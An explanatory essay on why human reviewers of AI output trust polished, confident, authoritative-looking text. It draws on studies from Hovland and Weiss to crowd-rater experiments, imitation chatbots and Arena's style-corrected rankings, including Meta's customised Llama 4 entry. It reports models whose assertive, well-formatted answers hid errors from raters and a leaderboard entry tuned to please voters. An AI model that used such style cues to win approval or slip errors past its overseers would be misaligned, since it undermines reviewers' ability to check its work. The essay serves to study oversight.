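# When human overseers trust an AI output because it sounds like a trusted source

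## Why people judge a message by its source and its style

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, but they can often check only part of it. Suppose a toxicologist at a chemicals regulator asks a language model, a program that writes replies after training on large amounts of text, whether a common solvent damages the kidneys. The three-page reply names a threshold dose, cites twenty studies and ends with a paragraph on limitations. The toxicologist has one afternoon to check it. She opens four of the studies and finds that they exist and roughly support the sentences citing them. She then has to decide how far to trust the other sixteen citations and the dose, which would take her a week to recompute.

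An overseer doesn't have time to verify every sentence she relies on, so she judges the ones she doesn't check partly by how they read and where they came from. Most of the time that is sensible. But a language model can give a wrong answer the same tone, format and vocabulary as a right one, and then those features no longer help her tell the two apart.

Three features of the reply are likely to sway her. The most obvious is its confident tone, as it gives the dose with no "probably". Tone is informative only where the writer has good calibration, meaning a match between how confident someone sounds and how often they are right. The second is that the reply looks like a review article in a toxicology journal, with headings, numbered references and a limitations paragraph. She has learned to trust review articles because referees and editors stand behind them, but no referee reviewed this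 reply. The third is that the reply has the same layout and voice as the model's last thirty answers, which she checked in full and found sound. That resemblance helps her only if the new question is about as hard as the old ones, and only because she had ground-truth feedback on those answers, meaning that she learned the correct answer after each judgment.

All three are style cues, features of how an output is presented that a reader takes as a sign of accuracy. Together they create surface plausibility, the polished, professional look an output can have whether or not it is correct. A source label is an explicit statement of who or what produced a text, such as a byline or a banner reading "AI-generated". Labels and style cues both affect source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy a reader believes the origin of a message to be. Style cues are part of the wording and layout,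 but anyone can add or remove a label without changing the text. Experimenters can therefore vary a label on its own, but to change a message's tone they have to change its words, which sometimes changes its meaning.

Language models often produce citations, structured replies and assertive phrasing, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls "expert mimicry". The paper argues that users come to confuse polish with reliability, because current models write fabricated material in the same fluent prose as fact. Its concern is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A toxicologist who doubts a wrong reply but files it anyway has still overrelied on it. Experiments that plant known errors can measure overreliance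 with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. (Some papers call it the false positive rate.) This differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and the two can move in opposite directions, as a later example shows.

### The name at the end of the article

Research on source credibility is much older than language models. At Yale University, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students a booklet of four short articles and varied the name printed at the end of each one. The articles addressed whether pharmacies should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, who was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would close cinemas. Each of these controversies had an article for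 and an article against, with the same number of facts, and either article could carry either of two names. For the submarine, the names were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, and *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. In a survey beforehand, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*.

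The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what looked like an unrelated national survey, then again straight after reading and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions and read four articles each, which gave 244 readings, half of them attributed to a credible source. Hovland and Weiss counted how many opinions moved towards the article's position and subtracted those that moved away. The net shift was 23.0% of cases for credible sources and 6.6% for sources the students distrusted.

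Students took in the facts about equally well either way, averaging 3.36 correct answers on a four-question quiz for articles with a credible name and 3.26 for the others, a difference well within chance. So the distrusted name did not stop them from reading carefully, but it did change how they judged the argument. Among students who already agreed with an article, 71.7% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the name was credible, compared with 51.2% when it was not. Among the rest, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. The reasoning was identical in both cases, so the students' opinion of the author affected their judgment of it. A reviewer in that position would probably feel that she had assessed the argument herself, without deferring to anybody.

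After four weeks the gap had closed. Agreement with the credible sources fell by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones rose by 7.4, leaving net shifts of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss called the delayed rise a sleeper effect, a term from Hovland's earlier work on army films. They proposed that people forget content at the same rate whoever wrote it, but that an untrusted name also makes them resist accepting the content, and this resistance fades faster than their memory of the content. A student would remember the claim about submarines but no longer connect it with *Pravda*. Hovland and Weiss could not show that the students who had forgotten the source were the ones whose agreement rose, because too few students remained for that analysis.

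The averages also hide large differences between topics. The submarine articles produced a net shift in opinion in 36.0% of cases under Oppenheimer's name and in none under *Pravda*'s, while the cinema articles were slightly more persuasive under a gossip columnist's name than under that of *Fortune* magazine. Each combination of topic and source had only about thirty readings, so the results for individual topics are weak evidence. Every article had a named source, so the data can't show whether trusted names increased belief or distrusted names reduced it, though Hovland and Weiss leaned towards the second explanation. The experiment also measured persuasion on disputed questions, so it can't be used to calculate a false acceptance rate. It does establish that a label can change acceptance while the text stays the same, and later researchers have used similar comparisons to study people's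 distrust of text labelled as AI.

### The Dr Fox lecture, and what its audience believed

A famous demonstration kept the manner of an expert but removed the content. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published it in 1973 in the *Journal of Medical Education*. They coached a professional actor to lecture as "Dr Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that 55 people attended over three sessions, with an hour of talk and half an hour of discussion. The listeners were psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. The script consisted of double talk, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. The audience rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that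 it was nonsense.

The demonstration is weak evidence that style alone deceives experts. The actor was given an impressive invented biography, so the effects of the source label and his style can't be separated. There was also no comparison group, and the questionnaire was poorly designed. A commenter in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* copied out its questions, which included whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and whether he used enough examples, and remarked that few of them are incompatible with nonsense. A listener could truthfully tick "yes" to most of them. Above all, nobody asked the audience what they had learned.

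Ware conceded that last point within a year and ran a proper experiment. For *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, Ware and Williams (1974) filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The three scripts covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, with filler replacing the omitted points, and the actor delivered each script once with enthusiasm, humour and warmth and once flatly. This time no one introduced him, which removed the label. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one version, then gave them a satisfaction questionnaire and a 26-question multiple-choice test. Complete data came from 207 students.

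| Delivery | Points covered | Mean test score (out of 26) | Mean satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 12.5 | 58.0 |
| Expressive | 14 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Expressive | 4 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| Flat | 26 | 9.5 | 48.7 |
| Flat | 14 | 7.7 | 35.5 |
| Flat | 4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |

When the delivery was flat, ratings fell from 48.7 to 35.5 as the lecture lost content. When it was expressive, ratings hardly changed. The three expressive groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, even though students whose lecture covered 26 points scored three points higher on the test than those whose lecture covered four. An engaging manner made the audience insensitive to how much substance the lecture had, a finding close to the original claim but supported by much better evidence.

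Students also scored higher on the test after the expressive lecture than after the flat one, at every level of content. Students who heard only four points from the lively lecturer did as well, at 9.5, as students who heard all 26 from the dull one. An audience that preferred the lively lecturer was therefore responding to a real difference in how much it would get from the hour, although Ware and Williams could not say whether those students had learned more or had only tried harder on the test. In either case, the lecturer's manner was a fair guide to how well students would score, but it could hide how little content a lecture contained.

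Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original footage to several samples of students and tested the standard objections one by one. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, lists the variations. Peer and Babad dropped the introduction that presented Fox as a world authority. They reversed the wording of the questions, in case people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains, and in some conditions warned students about that tendency. They also showed the film to graduate students who had been taught game theory. The ratings stayed favourable throughout, but when asked whether they had learned anything, almost all the students said no.

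The actor received favourable ratings even without the grand introduction, which suggests that his manner was enough to produce them. But when asked, the audience could judge separately whether they liked the performance and whether they believed it. Similarly, a finding that people rate polished AI answers as higher in quality does not yet show that they accept false ones. However, Peer and Babad's question prompted their students to stop and reflect, and a reviewer with forty outputs in the queue may not get such a prompt.

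Some scholars seem to have taken accounts of the Dr Fox lecture itself on trust. Kurtz reports that Mikhail Simkin, who studies how scientists cite, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who answered, five had watched the footage. Babad had also cited the article without seeing the film. An *Editorial* in the journal *ergo* misstates the lecture's topic as game theory applied to "physical education".

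Armstrong's own study examined the question in written text, which is mostly what people reviewing AI output read. He took the concluding sections of four published management papers and made them easier to read by cutting needless words, replacing hard words with easy ones and splitting long sentences, while trying not to change the content. For two of the four, he also wrote a harder version. He then asked management faculty at three American universities to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7, without telling them the journals or authors. Thirty-two replied, and nearly nine in ten of them had refereed for journals. They rated the easy versions significantly lower than the others, with ratings of 2.9 against 4.6 for one passage.

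Armstrong concluded that unintelligible writing impresses academics, though he called the support for this modest. His figures suggest a slightly different reading. The harder versions of two passages scored 3.6 and 4.1, a little below the 3.9 and 4.3 that the passages received as originally published, so extra difficulty did not raise the ratings. On this reading, a passage was rated lower when it stopped sounding like a management journal, which would mean that respondents favored writing that resembled a kind of document they trusted. Neither reading is secure with 32 respondents and four passages, but all the respondents were qualified to judge the research, and changing the style without changing the findings was enough to shift their judgment of it.

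### Following automated prompts

People can find a computer credible even when its messages have almost no style. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants watched instruments and responded to events. Some worked from the instruments alone, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the system, announced events and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but sometimes failed, and when it did, the instruments were still correct.

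The participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events because the aid had not flagged them, and errors of commission, following the aid's recommendations even though their training and the instruments in front of them contradicted it. This tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias.

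These errors reflect almost entirely the cue of resemblance to earlier correct outputs, because the aid had a good record and its messages were short prompts with no rhetoric. Checking also took little effort compared with the toxicologist's week of work, since the contrary evidence was on the same display. Similar errors of omission can occur when people review written work. Someone who asks a model to list the problems in a document, and who has found such lists reliable, may stop looking for problems that the list leaves out. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a similar tendency among doctors who use diagnostic software, though much of that evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies.

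### When people fall back on cues

Around 1980, psychologists developed theories of when people rely on cues like these. Chaiken (1980) contrasted processing a message in detail with relying on simple rules such as "experts can be trusted". In a similar theory, the elaboration likelihood model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people examine arguments closely when they are both motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on peripheral features such as who is speaking.

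*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman, shows how motivation affects persuasion. Students heard a case for a compulsory final exam in their main subject. Some believed the exam would start the following year and apply to them, while others believed it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the case was attributed to either a high-school class or a national commission on higher education. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

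People overseeing AI run out of ability to check its outputs before they run out of motivation. The toxicologist cares a great deal about getting the solvent right, and would read all twenty studies if there were time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the problem as one of limited time and attention. When a task demands more than people can process, they may default to relying on a model's output without verifying it. If that is correct, telling reviewers to be careful addresses their motivation, which is already sufficient. Giving them more time, or smaller pieces to check, would increase their ability.

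People also learn which cues to use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which one person receives advice from another over many rounds. People in these studies rely more on advisers who have been accurate and on advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy. In some of the studies, people adjusted how much they relied on the adviser without ever learning the right answers, for instance when the adviser's guesses were far worse than their own. Reviewers can't do this when oversight becomes hard, because a reviewer who cannot estimate the answer herself has nothing to compare the advice with.

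People also find a statement truer when it is easier to take in, even without applying any rule about experts. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easily read statements true more often, though the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. A common explanation is that things people have met before are easier to process, so a statement that is easy to process feels familiar and therefore true.

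Reber and Schwarz's readers favored text that was easy to read when judging whether a single sentence was true, while Armstrong's professors marked it down when judging whether the writer of a passage was competent. These results need not conflict, because the two groups were answering different questions. A well-written AI answer can have both advantages if its sentences are easy to read and its vocabulary belongs to the specialism. Neither experiment used AI text, so we don't know how far the two effects add up there.

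### How a useful cue stops working

None of this makes the use of cues irrational, and some arithmetic shows why. Take 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Suppose that polish appears in 90% of the correct ones and in 30% of the wrong ones, as it might when the people who write well are mostly the people who know the subject. Then 72 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones are polished, and the chance that a polished output is correct is

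72 / (72 + 6) = 92%.

Bayes' rule in its odds form gives the same result. Before considering style, the odds that an output is correct are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Polish is three times as common among correct outputs as among wrong ones (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), so seeing it raises the odds to 12 to 1, which is again 92%. An output without polish is correct 8 times in 22, or 36%.

In this world, a reviewer who accepts polished outputs and checks the rest is using her time well. She checks 22 outputs and finds 14 of the 20 errors, whereas checking 22 at random would have found between four and five on average. She misses the other six errors, a false acceptance rate of 30%, because she leaves 78 outputs unchecked.

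Suppose a language model now writes all 100 outputs. The same 80 are correct, but 90% of the correct outputs and 90% of the wrong ones are polished. That makes 72 correct and 18 wrong outputs among the polished ones, so 80% of them are correct, the same share as in the whole batch. Polish therefore no longer changes the odds that an output is correct. If the reviewer still accepts only polished outputs, she accepts 18 of the 20 errors, and her false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 90%.

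| | Polish on 30% of wrong outputs | Polish on 90% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Polished outputs (accepted) | 78 | 90 |
| Chance that a polished output is correct | 92% | 80% |
| Unpolished outputs (checked) | 22 | 10 |
| Errors found by checking | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| False acceptance rate | 30% | 90% |

She uses the same method in both columns, and the second may look like an improvement to her because more outputs pass, fewer need checking, and the checks find two faults instead of fourteen. Unless someone later tells her which accepted outputs were wrong, she could notice the difference only by tracking the error rate among the outputs she checks. That rate is 64% in the first case and 20% in the second, no higher than in the batch as a whole. She can test whether polish still helps separate correct outputs from wrong ones by also checking a random handful of the polished outputs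 and comparing their error rate with that of the outputs she already checks.

The example also shows why a false acceptance rate can mislead on its own. Suppose the model improves until 95 of its 100 outputs are correct, while 90% of all outputs, right or wrong, are still polished. The reviewer's false acceptance rate stays at 90%, but she now accepts only 4.5 errors on average, fewer than the six she accepted when polish was a useful cue. Polished outputs are correct 95% of the time, up from 92%. Her reviewing contributes almost nothing, yet the work she approves is better than before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those few errors can do and whether the model stays accurate on harder questions.

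### Complex writing in scientific manuscripts

The 90 and 30 percent figures are invented for the arithmetic, but researchers have measured the change for one style cue in one profession. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined 2.1 million papers that researchers posted online between January 2018 and June 2024, in three large archives covering the physical and computing sciences, biology, and the social sciences and law. Part of the study tested whether complex writing still goes with good research when a language model has helped write the paper.

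They first had to guess which papers had been written with a model's help. They took abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each version used particular words. They counted a later abstract as model-assisted if its vocabulary was closer to that of the rewritten versions. To measure complexity, they used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which combines average sentence length with syllables per word, and reversed its sign so that a higher value meant harder text. Armstrong had used the same score in 1980 to compare management journals. As a proxy for merit, they used whether a manuscript posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

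In all three archives, manuscripts with signs of a model's help were written in more complex prose than the rest. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among manuscripts without such signs, but with a lower chance among the assisted ones. This reversal held when Kusumegi and colleagues replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, the frequency of participial clauses, or promotional language, and when they controlled for field and month of posting. They found the same pattern in the 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, using the scores from about 28,000 referee reports as the measure of merit.

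If polish becomes more common in wrong outputs than in correct ones, the reader is worse off than in the second column of the table above, where polish is merely uninformative. Suppose 80% of a batch is correct, and polish appears on 70% of the correct outputs and 90% of the wrong ones. A polished output would then be correct 76% of the time, so a reviewer who still preferred polish would do worse than one who picked at random.

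Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-assisted language often disguises weak work, but they state that their data do not identify causes. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who heavily rewrite the model's text. A careful scientist who drafts with a model and spends a week revising will probably be classed as unassisted. The assisted group may therefore contain disproportionately many authors who left the model's prose as it was, and these authors may have hurried the research too. In that case, complex wording in the detected papers is a sign of haste. That would still be useful for an editor to know, but it is a narrower finding than one about model-assisted writing in general.

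Referees' judgments may be an imperfect measure of merit, because referees read the prose as well as the results. Armstrong's professors gave higher marks to the same findings when they were written in a more academic register. If referees do likewise, some of the old link between complexity and publication came from their response to style, and complexity was a somewhat weaker sign of merit than the unassisted papers suggest. Style may also explain part of the reversal. Referees in 2023 and 2024 may have learned to recognise a model's prose and marked it down, in which case their scores reflect dislike of the style as well as their view of the science. The data cannot separate that possibility from a real fall in quality. They do suggest that referees were not generally fooled by ornate prose, since the assisted papers that used it fared worse on average. The study did not test people with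 less time or expertise than a referee, who may respond differently.

All the manuscripts date from before July 2024, and the models that helped write them were far weaker than those of 2026. Newer models could make the prose harder to recognise, and could also improve the research itself and so restore some of the link. Kusumegi and colleagues say later studies will have to find out whether the effects grow, change or reverse.

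Polished prose has clearly become easier to produce, and this drives the whole change. Good academic prose used to take time and command of a subject, so it told readers something about the author, though it also reflected the author's native language. After signs of a model's help first appeared in their work, authors posted more papers than comparable colleagues who showed no such signs: 36.2% more in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% more in biology and 59.8% more in the social sciences. The increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43.0% to 89.3% depending on the archive. Many of them had presumably found writing in English hardest, so readers' trust in fluent prose had always partly penalized them for something unrelated to their science. Kusumegi and colleagues suspect that editors who can no longer go by the writing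 will turn to an author's pedigree and institution. Articles would then be judged by who wrote them again, and these researchers would lose part of what they had gained.

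## Chatbots that copied ChatGPT's style and the people who rated them

In early 2023, several groups used a cheap method to make a small language model sound like a much better one. Anyone could collect the conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that people were posting online and continue training a freely available model on them, so that it learned to reply as ChatGPT would. The developers of Vicuna, one of these copies, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Some people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

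### Small models trained on ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies. Their training set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people shared ChatGPT dialogues, with 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This training adjusts the parameters to make ChatGPT's reply to each user's question more probable, word by word. It rewards any resemblance to that reply without checking whether the reply is true.

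Seventy-one crowd workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. For each prompt, a worker saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a copy, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, made the same comparisons, and its ratings followed the same trends with a slightly larger preference for ChatGPT.

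Tests with known answers gave different results. ChatGPT scored 31% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of replies that exactly match the reference answer.

| Extra training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

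The broad mix produced the copies that the crowd liked, but it lowered both models' factual scores and did not improve their results on exam questions or programming problems. Format may explain part of the fall, since a chatty reply can contain the right fact and still fail an exact match. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a tension between conversational training and this kind of test. But ChatGPT is conversational too, and it scored 31. The last row of the table shows that copying can transfer knowledge when the copied answers cover the same kind of question as the test. A broad mix covers each subject too thinly for that, and a small model has far less knowledge of its own than ChatGPT.

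To find out what the copies had learned instead, the researchers compared each copy's replies with ChatGPT's on several features of style. They also collected a second ChatGPT reply to each prompt. ChatGPT's replies to the same prompt vary, so the similarity between the two is a rough upper limit on how closely any copy could match it.

| Resemblance to a ChatGPT reply | LLaMA before copying | Copy with the most training | Second ChatGPT reply |
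|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words used | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Tone took the least training to copy. A chatbot trained on less than a seventh of the data had already reached 99% on tone, while its use of lists was still at 50%.

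One example of what a rater saw is a pair of answers to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both methods train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE lets the program act, adds up the reward, and makes the actions it took more or less likely depending on the total. The updates are noisy because a high total may be luck. An actor-critic method adds a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given position, so that the update can depend on whether the program did better or worse than expected.

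ChatGPT's reply opened with an overview, listed three differences between REINFORCE and actor-critic methods, and closed with a summary. It correctly explained that the critic makes the updates less noisy. The copy's reply also had an overview, a list and a summary, and it ended with a sensible-sounding caveat that the choice of method depends on the problem. But it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for every action and actor-critic methods as using only one, when REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answer mostly correct and the copy's completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could not have told the two apart by layout or tone.

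The copies imitated a trusted source about as literally as possible, but the experiment shows less about the raters than that pair of answers suggests. Raters gave an overall preference and were not asked whether the answers were true. Many prompts probably had no factual answer to get wrong, since requests to generate text were the largest category in a sample of the ShareGPT queries. Gudibande and colleagues did not count how many preferred answers contained errors, so their data give no false acceptance rate. Some of the praise was also deserved, because LLaMA without the imitation training often strayed from the task and the copies stayed on it. Because the answers were unlabelled, the study can't show whether raters recognised ChatGPT's manner and trusted it, or would have liked confident, well-organised prose from any source.

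The models are long out of date, as is any estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, but the mismatch between ratings and test scores is still informative. Adding more copied conversations had little effect on ratings or test scores. Starting from a larger model raised both, so the raters could detect some differences in quality. They still gave high ratings to models that had most of ChatGPT's style and much less of its knowledge.

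### Confident and cautious versions of an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked people about errors directly. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, sometimes with a hidden instruction about the manner of the reply. The instruction was either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, to use simple words, or to use technical language.

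This produced 1,500 replies. One group of crowd workers rated the replies' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a second group marked whether each reply contained particular kinds of error. A third group rated how assertive and complex the replies were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked 300 replies themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the true rates. They left out the model's refusals, which the cautious instruction had made much more common. The last column below is the first rate divided by the second.

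| Version of the reply | Factual errors reported by crowd | Factual errors found by careful check | Crowd rate as share of checked rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple wording | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex wording | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Of the three tones, crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive replies, which had the most, and the most in cautious replies, which had the fewest. Even if every error they reported was real, they missed about 91% of the wrong assertive replies and 43% of the wrong cautious ones. These are rough minimums for the false acceptance rate, because any false alarms would mean the workers missed even more.

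These workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, at a median rate above £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two replies for seven kinds of error, which is too little time for much searching. But they also missed errors that needed no search, such as inconsistencies, where a reply misstates something in the prompt. If the reply summarised a news article, for example, the article was on the screen. Careful checking found inconsistencies in 19.3% of assertive replies, but the workers reported them in only 2.6%. For cautious replies, the figures were 14.6% and 8.5%.

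The sample of checked replies was small. Three hundred replies spread over five versions leave about sixty for each, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% amounts to something like fourteen wrong replies against six. Hosking and colleagues checked the replies themselves and acknowledge that this was not strictly unbiased. The hidden instructions also changed the content of the replies, not just their tone. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be false, so nobody in the study read the same claim in two tones. The comparison between reported and actual errors partly makes up for that, and it shows the same pattern for both kinds of error.

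Complex wording had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported, although the replies that used it contained somewhat fewer errors. Confidence misled people in this experiment, whereas academic prose had swayed Armstrong's professors.

Replies rated as more assertive also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. The cautious replies received the worst ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since people may think an answer sounds confident because it is good. They also report early signs that training a model on human approval raises its assertiveness more than its quality.

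An earlier part of the study, with 900 other replies, tested which faults lower an overall rating. Refusing the request lowered it the most, and factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it far less. The workers also saw some replies that had been written for a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less factual, yet workers marked more factual errors in them. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions. A reviewer with a checklist could do the same, and pass a polished output on several items because of a single good impression.

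### Taking style out of a ranking

The same problem affects the public rankings that many people use to choose a model. The best known, Arena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. The names therefore can't bias the counted votes, but the style of the answers can still influence them.

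Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. Each language model has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two scores, and a computer finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. In August 2024 the group that ran the site introduced a correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds terms for style to the same equation:

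P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, either their length or their number of headings, lists or bold passages. Each g is a weight estimated from the votes at the same time as the scores. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra words matter more in a reply of 40 words than in one of 520. LMSYS then puts all the features on a common scale. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whoever wrote it, the length weight accounts for that tendency, and a and b describe how the models would do if their answers had matched in style.

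Length had a weight of 0.249, and the three formatting features had weights of 0.031 or less. At length's weight, an answer one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56% of the votes between two equally strong models. That advantage is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. It matters because the models in these rankings are close together. The top four models for creative writing were within seven points of each other on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

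The correction moved some models a long way. Among the larger changes in the overall ranking of August 2024 were these:

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length only | Corrected for formatting only | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

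The small, inexpensive models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini had ranked level with much larger ones, but fell behind them after the correction for style. OpenAI's leading model stayed first under every version of the correction, so style did not explain the whole ranking. Correcting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, even though the formatting weights are small when the equation includes both. Long answers usually contain more lists and headings, so if the equation leaves out length, the formatting weights include part of its effect. The weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when the equation included only formatting.

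### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 it became clear that a developer could tune a model for these voters. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick but entered a different version in the ranking. LMArena said on 8 April that Meta should have made clearer that this entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, said it would add the publicly downloadable version, and changed its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025) describes the entry's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

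Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", and the entry's name contained the word "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the ranking site did not specifically forbid customised versions. But nothing in the ranking showed that the scored model was different from the one readers could download. When the downloadable version joined the ranking a few days later, it ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

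The published contests don't establish that emoticons and long answers explain the whole gap between the two versions, which may have differed in other ways. The votes also did not measure whether either version was more accurate. That month the site extended its correction to cover emoji and emotional tone, using one of Google's models to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Arena reports that Meta's experimental entry and xAI's Grok-3 then fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. So tone probably accounts for part of the success of Meta's entry, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

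A developer can end up with such a model without trying to please voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents developers who privately tested models on LMArena and published only selected scores. If a company submits several versions and releases the one that voters like best, it selects for whatever sways voters, including style. LMArena disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, including its figure for the share of open models in the ranking. The site still lets companies test unreleased models under code names and presents this as a way for the public to influence which models move forward.

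### How Arena treats style in late 2026

Style correction has since become a normal part of the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site went back to uncorrected scores for search-based answers because style had different effects there. This implies that corrected scores were already the default for ordinary chat. Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without the correction. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, also corrects for style in its rival ranking, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

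Voters have not obviously learned to discount style. LMArena (2025) found that the style weights in its votes were fairly stable from April to July 2025. Voters on such a site choose an answer without finding out whether it was correct, so they have little opportunity to learn.

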